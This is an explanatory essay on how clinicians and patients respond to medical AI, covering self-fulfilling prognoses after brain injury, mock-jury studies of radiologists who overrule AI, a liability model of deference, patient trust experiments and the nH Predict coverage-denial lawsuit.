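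European guidelines list several warning signs of a poor outcome. Among patients with at least two of these signs, nobody regained independence, whether doctors continued treatment or withdrew support, so there was no evidence that withdrawal had prevented a good recovery. With continued treatment, 15% to 25% of the matched patients survived with severe disability. But when Lagebrant and colleagues included patients with fewer signs, 18% of the matched Korean patients and 26% of the Italian ones regained independence, compared with at most one patient in the group whose doctors had withdrawn support.

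Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 17% to 18% of all patients whose doctors withdrew support might otherwise have had a good outcome. No patient with two or more signs had a good outcome, so those who might have had one would mostly be patients whose prognosis was uncertain. The estimate depends on how well the groups matched, and they came from different countries and kinds of study.

Expert opinion also suggests that some of these deaths were avoidable, though perhaps not many. In Elmer, Coppler and colleagues' *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), 38 specialists reviewed 1,431 patients who had died after withdrawal of life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. For 63.8% of the patients, at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or higher, but for 85.8%, every reviewer put it below 10%. These estimates are opinions, and the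 specialists knew the patients had died, so they can't establish how many would have lived.

### What an algorithm learns from these deaths

Most of these predictions came from clinicians, guidelines and conventional scores, so they are not evidence that AI discourages objections. But an AI system trained on hospital records will learn from deaths that followed earlier predictions. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*. Their model predicts deaths in hospital among patients with acute brain injuries and other severe neurological conditions, but their records did not reliably distinguish deaths after life support was withdrawn from deaths despite full treatment. In an outside test, about 70% of the patients the model classified as high-risk survived to leave hospital, and Cheng and colleagues warn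 against using it alone to justify withdrawing life support.

The records also reflect local habits. In *Machine Learning Models to Predict Withdrawal of Life-sustaining Therapy*, a hospital's usual withdrawal rate was among the three most important predictors of whether doctors would withdraw support after a severe brain injury. An algorithm trained on deaths at a hospital that withdraws support early could therefore make that hospital's practice look like a fact about the patient's injury.

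Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues surveyed 38 neurocritical care clinicians in September 2025 for *Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*. Of these, 65% thought AI could help in discussions about withdrawing life support, but 87% were concerned about relying on it too much. Shawn Eagle, who led a study of recovery after severe brain injury, says in UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) that existing prognostic models "were never designed to make individual patient decisions". In his study, more than a third of the patients who were fully dependent at three months had regained at least partial independence by two years.

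Waiting gives doctors a chance to see evidence against a pessimistic prediction. According to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding whether to withdraw treatment. When the outlook is still unclear, *Timing of neuroprognostication in the ICU* suggests that doctors and families consider a time-limited trial of treatment. But Eagle says that patients who eventually recover well often do not follow commands until nearly two weeks after a severe injury, so 72 hours may be too short for some.

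Developers can also change what their systems learn from. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Mertens and colleagues recommend training on data from countries where doctors seldom withdraw life support, while accounting for other differences in care. They see no easy way to collect the same evidence elsewhere, because doctors would have to continue treatment they expect to leave the patient with an unacceptable quality of life.

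## The legal cost of overruling an algorithm: the mock jury studies

A clinician may believe an algorithm is wrong and follow it anyway, because she expects to be blamed if she overrules it and the patient is harmed. In a hospital's records this looks just like automation bias, but clearer explanations or better training would do little to change it, since the clinician already doubts the advice.

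Radiologists have particular reason to worry about lawsuits because they use AI extensively and a missed finding can kill. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI's effects on the profession, cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% of respondents said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, which could give a patient's lawyer evidence that the radiologist disagreed with the AI. General anxiety about lawsuits doesn't show that radiologists defer to AI, and researchers have mostly studied whether they would have good reason to defer.

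### Missed findings before a mock jury

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), they presented two hypothetical malpractice cases to more than 1,300 people. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

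Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that when the AI had flagged the abnormality, mock jurors sided against the radiologist 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% of the time in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had also found nothing. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something the AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

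Jurors may have sensible reasons for drawing this distinction. Dismissing an AI's warning can be a worse lapse than overlooking something the AI also missed. If the AI missed the bleed too, perhaps the bleed was hard to see. But jurors in these cases hear about one flag that turned out to be right, while a radiologist has to decide about flags before knowing which are false alarms. Most of the Epic sepsis model's alerts were false, for example, and a jury that heard about only one true alert wouldn't know that.

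Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes made them more lenient, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* This suggests that some of the penalty came from jurors overestimating the AI's reliability. A hospital that measures its software's false alarms may therefore help protect its radiologists as well as its patients.

Mock jurors read a short description of a case, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can still affect the outcome.

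A more serious limitation is that both cases involve a finding the radiologist missed, so they provide no evidence about a radiologist who follows a false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a biopsy. Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering more scans and examinations, a practice known as defensive medicine.

### An opinion recorded before the AI's

Bernstein's group used the brain bleed scenario again in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

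In one version of the story, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the AI. Among participants who heard about a single reading, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) among those who heard about two. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, is 11 to 33 percentage points.

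The radiologist had the same warning and made the same mistake in both versions. Jurors may have credited the effort of a second look, or they may have taken the first reading as proof that the radiologist had thought independently. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no version had the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result on the screen. The single-reading result closely matches the 72.9% from the earlier study, which used the same hypothetical case, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

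Recording a first opinion seems to make it legally safer for a clinician to disagree with the AI, whether or not it also makes her more accurate. The protection is far from complete, since more than half of the jurors still sided with the patient. Reading every scan twice also takes time, and a hurried radiologist could treat the first reading as a formality.

### Why a doubtful clinician might comply

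*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a decision-maker who faces personal consequences for rejecting an algorithm's advice and being wrong. The decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as a doctor ordering a follow-up scan, and a risky one, such as sending the patient home.

An unnecessary scan has a cost of $c_I$, and sending home a patient who is ill has a cost of $c_{II}$. The doctor also bears an extra cost if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. This extra cost is $\Delta_{II}$ if she sends an ill patient home against advice to scan, and $\Delta_I$ if she scans a healthy patient against advice to send them home. She takes the risky action only if her estimate of the probability of illness is no higher than a threshold, $p^R$, which depends on the recommendation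 $R$:

$$p^R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c_I + \Delta_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_I} & \text{if the algorithm recommends the risky action} \\[2ex] \dfrac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}} & \text{if the algorithm recommends the safe action} \end{cases}$$

Her estimate already accounts for the algorithm's advice. The extra costs change only how much risk she is willing to accept, not what she believes about the patient.

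Suppose an unnecessary scan is a loss of 1 unit and a missed illness is a loss of 9. The threshold for scanning is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose also that the algorithm recommends a scan, and that missing an illness against that advice would add a loss of 10 units for the doctor in legal trouble. Her threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. If she puts a patient's risk at 7%, the expected losses are as follows.

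| | Send the patient home | Order the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra cost | 0.07 × 9 = 0.63 | 0.93 × 1 = 0.93 |
| With the extra cost | 0.07 × 19 = 1.33 | 0.93 × 1 = 0.93 |

She thinks the patient should go home, but she orders the scan. Across 100 such patients, scanning them all costs 30 units more than sending them all home, even after counting the seven illnesses that would be missed by sending them home.

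A risk score can create the same pressure if doctors treat a high score as advice to act. In one version of the model, the extra cost grows in proportion to the score. If it is 10 units multiplied by the score, a score of 20% lowers the doctor's threshold from 10% to 8.3%, and a score of 90% lowers it to 5.3%. A stronger recommendation would then discourage her from overruling it even if it didn't change her own estimate of the risk.

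Advice to do more is also likely to be harder to reject than advice to do less. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unneeded test may have to answer to an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. Even without the threat of a lawsuit, the same decision rule follows if people judge outcomes against what the recommended action would have achieved and mind losses more than they value equal gains.

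The extra penalty applies only when the doctor is wrong, so it has no effect on her when she is certain and the most influence in difficult cases. But some workplaces penalise any departure from the advice, for example by making staff justify every exception to a manager, and legal protection would not solve this problem. In the scan example, if the penalty for each departure were more than 1 unit, the doctor would order the scan even for a patient she knew to be healthy.

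McLaughlin and Spiess offer a theory, which doesn't show how large these costs are for real doctors. They also assume that the doctor and the algorithm's designer agree on how bad each kind of error is. If doctors already took missed illnesses too lightly, pressure to follow the algorithm could improve their decisions.

### When the algorithm should keep quiet

In this model, a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no advice would. This can happen when the extra costs are high and the doctor has much more information about the patient than the algorithm has, because she ends up following the algorithm anyway.

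The designer can reduce the harm by changing when the algorithm gives advice. If doctors find advice to scan hard to reject, the algorithm should generally recommend scanning somewhat less often. It could also return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if doctors face no extra penalty for their decision after a "don't know", a suitably designed system of this kind does at least as well as the doctor alone or the algorithm alone, whichever is better.

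Software that shows risk scores has no explicit advice to remove, so one proposal is to withhold some scores. In the scan example, doctors might take any score above 10% as a recommendation to scan. Scores of 9% and 11% indicate almost the same risk, but the second exposes the doctor to the extra liability for overruling a recommendation and halves the risk she will accept. Hiding scores close to 10% would lose little information and leave her free to use her own judgement. Hiding very high or very low scores would withhold information she needs.

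The proposal depends on doctors treating the absence of a score as neutral rather than reassuring. The missing flags in the mental health emergency experiment raised the same problem. A hidden score might also remain in the hospital's records and be disclosed in a lawsuit. The hospital could struggle to explain to a jury why it had withheld an 11% cancer risk from the patient's doctor, so a policy meant to reduce the doctor's legal exposure might increase the hospital's.

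### Does following unusual advice protect a doctor?

AI systems sometimes recommend treatment that departs from standard care. Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed such advice would be more exposed to lawsuits, because malpractice law favours customary treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this prediction on a representative sample of US adults in March 2020 (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021).

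Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

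Public familiarity with AI has changed a great deal since the original experiment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated it in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of lay juries. The table gives the average ratings, where a higher number means participants judged the decision more reasonable.

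| AI's advice and the physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The published rating for German physicians in the third row is 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale. The paper's other statistics imply about 6.1.)

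All four groups thought worst of the physician who rejected advice to give the standard dose, but that physician had both overruled the AI and given a nonstandard dose. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of overruling the AI. Among US adults in 2020, physicians who gave the standard dose were rated 5.77 when the AI had recommended it and 4.55 when the AI had recommended the nonstandard dose, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was also 1.22 for physicians who gave the nonstandard dose. US jurors therefore seem to judge a doctor somewhat more favorably when she follows the AI's recommendation, whichever dose she gives.

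By 2023 both of these differences had shrunk to 0.42 points but remained statistically significant. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the two experiments also recruited through different companies and worded the question slightly differently. In Germany, the AI's support made a clear difference to lay people only for the standard dose, and to physicians only for the nonstandard dose.

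These results give little legal guidance to a doctor who receives unusual advice. In 2020, US adults rated accepting it slightly more reasonable than rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference in any of their groups and called the two choices statistically equivalent. Their equivalence test was lenient, because it counted differences of up to half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points, as equivalent. That is more than the 0.71 points by which US adults in 2023 lowered their ratings when a doctor rejected standard advice. Still, no group's ratings supported the prediction that following unusual advice is clearly more dangerous than refusing it.

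These experiments partly fill a gap left by the radiology cases, because they include doctors who harmed a patient by accepting advice. But no participant judged a doctor who had rightly overruled bad advice. Such cases don't reach court, because the patient is unharmed and there is no lawsuit.

The ratings also differ from verdicts. By 2023, the average rating in every group was above the midpoint of the scale, even for the physician who rejected standard advice. The German physicians worked at academic hospitals and may lack the forensic experience of court experts. Tobia and colleagues caution that a doctor should weigh the chance of harming the patient as well as the chance of being held liable. If she is confident the AI's advice is dangerous, rejecting it may also be her best protection against a lawsuit.

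### Protection for doctors who say no

Courts have few precedents for malpractice cases involving AI. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Doctors who are free to overrule the software can therefore bear most of the blame. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted in Bettelheim's later article noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

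The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to change this. In October 2026 it published a framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that, after a November 9 decision by its House of Delegates, the AMA will also campaign for laws that protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. It also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

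The most important legal protection for encouraging challenge is one that covers doctors who decline AI advice. A law that shielded only doctors who used AI as intended would make following the advice safer without changing the risk of overruling it, so doctors would have more reason to comply. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, protecting doctors who decline would reduce $\Delta_{II}$, the extra penalty for wrongly failing to act when the algorithm advised acting.

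Such a law could also leave some patients without compensation. In the brain bleed case, the AI was right, so its vendor would not be liable for a defect. If the law also shielded the radiologist, the patient might have nobody to sue. Legislators could avoid this by protecting the decision to reject the AI's advice while still holding the radiologist responsible for reading the scan carelessly, but a jury might find it hard to separate the two.

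The AMA also wants hospitals and insurers to bear responsibility for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that a new California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. A legal right to disagree may not reassure a doctor who expects a jury to hold the disagreement against her. The AMA's demand that AI companies be required to disclose how well their products perform could help, because defence lawyers would then have error rates like those that made Bernstein's mock jurors more lenient.

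## How patients respond when doctor and algorithm agree or disagree

Unlike jurors, who judge a disagreement between a doctor and an algorithm after the patient has been harmed, a patient who learns of it earlier can still ask a question, refuse the treatment or see another doctor. She may have less reason to do so if the algorithm agrees with her doctor. If they disagree, she could doubt either or both.

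### A second reading of a lung scan

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) describes a spring 2024 experiment that asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Participants read the scan report and a transcript of a follow-up conversation. A low-risk reading described a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. A medium-risk reading described a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% risk and recommended more detailed imaging immediately. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologist's and the AI's readings. Participants then rated their agreement with the radiologist's recommendation from 1 to 6 and chose one of the two options for themselves.

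| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Agreement with radiologist | Chose the radiologist's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Wait | Wait | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Test now | Wait | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Wait | Test now | 4.01 | 47.9% |

About 37% of participants chose immediate imaging against the radiologist's advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the radiologist. Based on a rough confidence interval from the published counts, the AI's agreement is unlikely to have raised or lowered that share by more than about 7 percentage points.

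When the AI recommended testing and the radiologist recommended waiting, the share of participants choosing immediate imaging rose to 52%, even though the two readings of the nodule differed by only 2 mm. Participants also rated the radiologist lower as a provider, at 6.82 out of 10 compared with 7.45 when there was no AI.

In the study by Madanay and colleagues, the radiologist's opinion carried more weight than the AI's when the two disagreed. The two groups that saw a disagreement had the same pair of readings, with only the sources swapped. In the group where the radiologist recommended immediate imaging, 64.5% chose it, compared with 52.1% where the AI recommended it. Madanay and colleagues suggest that patients may trust AI over a clinician when the AI finds something more, but these figures point to a smaller role for the AI.

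Ordinary caution could explain much of the asymmetry, since an unnecessary scan is usually a smaller mistake than a missed cancer. Someone who averaged the two risk estimates would get about 6%, which is in the range where the report recommended immediate imaging. They would follow the advice to test more, whether it came from the radiologist or the algorithm. So participants who rejected the radiologist's advice to wait may have been reasoning well.

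The experiment had no group in which a radiologist recommended immediate imaging without AI input or with the AI's support, so the rating of 4.63 has no proper baseline. The radiologist might have scored higher if the AI hadn't disagreed.

*Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?* (Detjen, Densky and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 339 participants chose whether to have a biopsy after breast screening, with advice from a physician and an AI. When both recommended the biopsy, 99% chose it, and when both advised against it, 25% did. When only the AI recommended it, 66% chose it. The paper also reports that 97% followed the physician when the two disagreed, which is compatible with the 66% only if it refers to cases where the physician recommended the biopsy. On that reading, the AI's support for a biopsy raised the share choosing one by 41 points when the physician advised against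 it, while the AI's opposition lowered the share by about 2 points when the physician recommended it. If patients behave this way in clinics, an algorithm could prompt them to question a doctor who advises against a biopsy, but would seldom make them question one who recommends it.

### Preferences for more or less care

Madanay and colleagues also asked participants how they generally approach medical decisions. About 40% were "maximizers", who lean towards taking action and doing everything possible, and 19% were "minimizers", who prefer to wait and do only what is necessary. Compared with people in the middle, maximizers agreed 0.82 points more with a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI did, and 0.47 points less with one who recommended less testing. Minimizers agreed 0.43 points less with the radiologist who recommended more testing. The average of 4.63 therefore combines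 reactions in opposite directions.

These preferences made no significant difference when the radiologist recommended waiting and the AI agreed or was absent. Maximizers seem to have objected to waiting only after the AI offered them an alternative. A patient may have a vague wish for more care and not voice it until someone else recommends more. (Participants answered the questions about preferences after reading the scenario, which may have influenced their answers.)

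When a radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, minimizers didn't agree with the radiologist significantly more than people in the middle did, though they might have been expected to welcome that advice. Madanay and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. Minimizers may have thought the AI was more accurate and followed it whether it recommended more testing or less, which would be a form of automation bias in patients. Or a raised risk of cancer may have frightened them into wanting the test.

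### Does the algorithm's agreement reassure patients?

*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 135 US adults had an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, then offered to consult an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed. When CareBot agreed, participants found the recommendation more credible but the doctor lazier. Disagreement made them see more medical uncertainty, which lowered their trust in the doctor.

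Penn State's announcement, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, reports that the benefits of agreement and the harms of disagreement appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like. It gives no effect sizes. It also links the impression of laziness to disagreement, but the abstracts of the paper and of an earlier conference version, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients' Trust in Their Doctors?* (2025), link it to agreement.

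The evidence for the condition about human-likeness is weaker than it sounds because participants formed their own impressions of Dr. Alex, whereas the researchers randomly chose CareBot's answer. Participants who found Dr. Alex human-like may have been more engaged in the session and so paid more attention to the second opinion. With 135 participants, the groups were also small. Since the "doctor" was an AI, the results may not apply to a human physician whom a patient has known for years.

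Disagreement lowered confidence in the doctor in both experiments, but in the lung-scan experiment it did so only when the AI recommended more testing. CareBot and Dr. Alex disagreed about whether a therapy suited the participant, so neither recommended an obviously more cautious choice. The results for agreement are harder to reconcile. The lung-scan participants judged the recommendation overall, so extra credibility and an impression of laziness could have cancelled each other out. Dr. Alex also asked for help in front of the patient, whereas the lung-scan participants read two finished opinions. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

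Doctors may gain nothing by advertising that they agree with AI. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 participants viewed an online profile saying that a doctor's diagnoses matched those of either AI systems or human experts 90% of the time. Neither claim significantly changed the doctor's credibility or participants' intention to visit. Among participants who didn't strongly believe in the strengths of machines, the claim about AI made the doctor seem less competent and less trustworthy. Some participants may have wondered about the 10% of diagnoses that didn't match.

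Agreement may be more persuasive when it supports the patient's own opinion. In an experiment in *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), lay people diagnosed written cases. When an AI voice agreed with them, they became more confident and then changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of trials, compared with 45.7% when it disagreed.

### Patients want doctors to judge for themselves

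Patients may react to how a doctor uses an algorithm even if they never learn what it concluded. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which reports two experiments with 489 and 570 people in Germany. Participants averaged about 25 years old, and most were employees studying part-time. They imagined four eye consultations, including an emergency and a glaucoma check. In some versions the AI only highlighted features of the retinal images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor saw the AI's output from the start or only after making an independent assessment. The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment, on scales from 1 to 7.

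| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features, seen from the start | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted features, seen after own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen from the start | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Participants trusted the decision least when the doctor had seen the AI's diagnosis from the start. The AI's diagnosis did not reduce trust if the doctor had made an assessment first. In their comments, many participants feared that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, which helps to explain this result. One thought it essential that "the physician questions the results and does not blindly trust the AI". Bernstein's mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan alone.

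Lower trust seldom came with less willingness to follow the advice. In the first experiment, willingness didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. In the second, the lowest rating, 5.38, was significantly below the two ratings for highlighted features but not significantly below the 5.54 for a doctor without AI. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every consultation ended with a worrying result that called for action, so following the advice may have seemed the safe choice. The same caution that led people to reject a radiologist's advice to wait could have led these participants to comply. Most participants also gave high ratings, which left little room for differences to show.

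Real patients may not notice how their doctor uses AI. In the second experiment, 189 of 850 respondents failed a question about this, and the researchers excluded them. The descriptions were deliberately subtle, but respondents only had to read them, while a worried patient in a short appointment has more to think about.

Patients may also want an independent doctor yet be uncomfortable when that doctor disagrees with the software. For a research project on AI in diabetes and obstetric care, a patient panel reviewed six imagined consultations. When the clinician rejected the AI's recommendation, panel members did not know whom to believe, and some wondered why the clinic used the AI at all. One expected to "lose confidence all round". The panel also thought people would blame the clinician if the patient came to harm, particularly after a rejected recommendation. A panel discussion can't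 show how common these reactions are. But if a doctor goes along with the AI to avoid such reactions, her patient sees the two agree and doesn't know that the doctor had doubts.

How a doctor explains a disagreement could affect what the patient does about it. In Penn State's announcement, lead author Cheng Chen suggests that a doctor could mention that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring and offer to explore them together. Her colleague S. Shyam Sundar recommends explaining why the AI might be wrong, for example because its data came mostly from white, Western patients and this patient is not Western. Sundar's approach gives the patient a reason she can examine, while Chen's may preserve trust partly by leaving her unaware of the disagreement and therefore unable to ask about it. The experiment did not test either approach. Madanay and colleagues describe a related dilemma,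 in which presenting both recommendations may burden patients with choosing between them, while presenting only one may be paternalistic if both are reasonable.

### Disputing an algorithm's claims about oneself

The lung-scan participants could not check the size of a nodule. Patients know much more about their own feelings and behaviour, so when an algorithm makes a claim about these, they may want to dispute the algorithm directly instead of going through a doctor.

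Sonig, Deeney and colleagues (2024), in *What patients and caregivers want to know when consenting*, interviewed 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 20 caregivers in 2023 about tools that infer a person's mood or mental health from data such as voice, movement and phone use. Adolescents wanted to know how a tool had reached its conclusions and to be able to contest those that contradicted their own experience. One said that an algorithm's output "might not even be true" and wanted someone to check the patterns with the person concerned. Another imagined software that would prompt users to explain an unusual reading or dismiss it as a fluke.

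Questions of this kind came up in interviews with 18 of the 20 adolescents and 12 of the 20 caregivers. Sonig and colleagues counted questions about evidence and explanations in the same category, so these figures don't show how many people wanted to contest an inference. The samples are too small to establish that adolescents care about this more than caregivers do. More caregivers than adolescents raised consent and control over the data (15 of 20, compared with 7 of 20).

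The adolescents were describing what they would want, and a teenager who says in an interview that she would dispute a diagnosis may stay silent in front of a psychiatrist. Their suggestions are still useful to designers because they would let patients object before the diagnosis. At that stage, a patient can correct a misread mood with one answer, but once a clinician has recorded a disorder based on that misreading, the patient has to argue against the clinician as well.

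### What patients report doing in real consultations

Many patients now bring an AI's opinion to their doctor. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 adults in China who had asked an AI about their symptoms. They then surveyed 546 people who had done the same and had also seen a health professional in the previous six months.

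Agreement between the doctor and the AI seemed to settle some doubts. One patient with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news, but the AI and the physician both attributed the pain to recent meals. The patient then became more willing to accept the diagnosis and trusted the doctor more. Whether this agreement was helpful depends on whether the diagnosis was correct.

When the AI and the doctor differed, the interviewees usually asked questions or consulted another physician. One had a painful gum infection, feared losing a tooth, and had learned from the AI that irrigation might help. When the dentist recommended an extraction, the patient asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. Another had radiating pain that, according to the AI, could be shingles. The first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. The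 patient's trust in that physician fell only after a second physician confirmed that shingles could cause such pain.

Many interviewees hid the AI's role in their questions, and one feared the doctor would take its use as a sign of distrust. Those who mentioned the AI generally described helpful responses and fuller explanations. But they may have mentioned it because they already expected a good reception, so other patients might not get the same response.

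People willing to discuss their use of AI gave these accounts from memory. The survey adds little about disagreement, because it did not ask about specific conflicts, and a respondent's AI consultation and medical visit could have concerned different illnesses. Respondents who reported more agreement between AI and physicians also trusted physicians more, but that trust could have shaped how they remembered the agreement. The chatbot trial at a Chinese hospital is stronger evidence that AI can change what patients do, since patients with access to the chatbot complied less with their physicians. However, a patient can leave a prescription unfilled without telling the doctor why, which gives the doctor no chance to answer the objection.

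None of these studies observed patients speaking up, refusing treatment or seeking a second opinion in response to an algorithm. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, suggest measures for real visits, such as how often patients introduce AI-generated material and whether a disagreement changes the plan or leads to follow-up. Medical records would miss many of these challenges because patients conceal where their questions came from. Researchers could instead randomly choose which patients learn the AI's opinion, record the consultations and interview the patients afterwards. They would also need to find out whose advice was right.

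## Coverage denials by algorithm and the patient's right to appeal: the nH Predict case

When patients appeal an insurer's refusal to pay, they leave a record, unlike when they doubt a doctor but say nothing. The best-known dispute about algorithms and appeals concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, owns the tool. UnitedHealth also sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

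Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a lawsuit, filed in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict to deny care. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions, and no court has ruled on that claim.

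### From an estimate to a denial

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool's outputs include the patient's likely functional gains, the help she will need at home, her risk of returning to hospital and an estimated length of stay. The output is in form a descriptive flag, because it forecasts the stay without recommending that the insurer stop paying.

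About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients through their stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and rehabilitation. Coordinators use nH Predict to help choose the date of each patient's next review. On that date, they collect the facility's records and either approve more days or refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. Coordinators cannot deny coverage. UnitedHealth Group says the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

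Even if this account is accurate, the estimate could affect when patients lose coverage. A patient first reviewed on day 17 can be denied coverage eight days earlier than one first reviewed on day 25. This could happen even if the physician who signs the denial never saw the estimate. The company says, however, that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the final schedule.

In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described a naviHealth document for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. The tool projected 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. This match has at least three possible explanations. Staff may have enforced the estimate, they may have scheduled a review for that date and found that the patient no longer qualified, or the forecast may have been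 accurate. Investigators would need many cases to separate these explanations, including patients who clearly recovered more slowly than the tool predicted.

Staff targets would be stronger evidence of pressure. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news outlet STAT that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that this was a target for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

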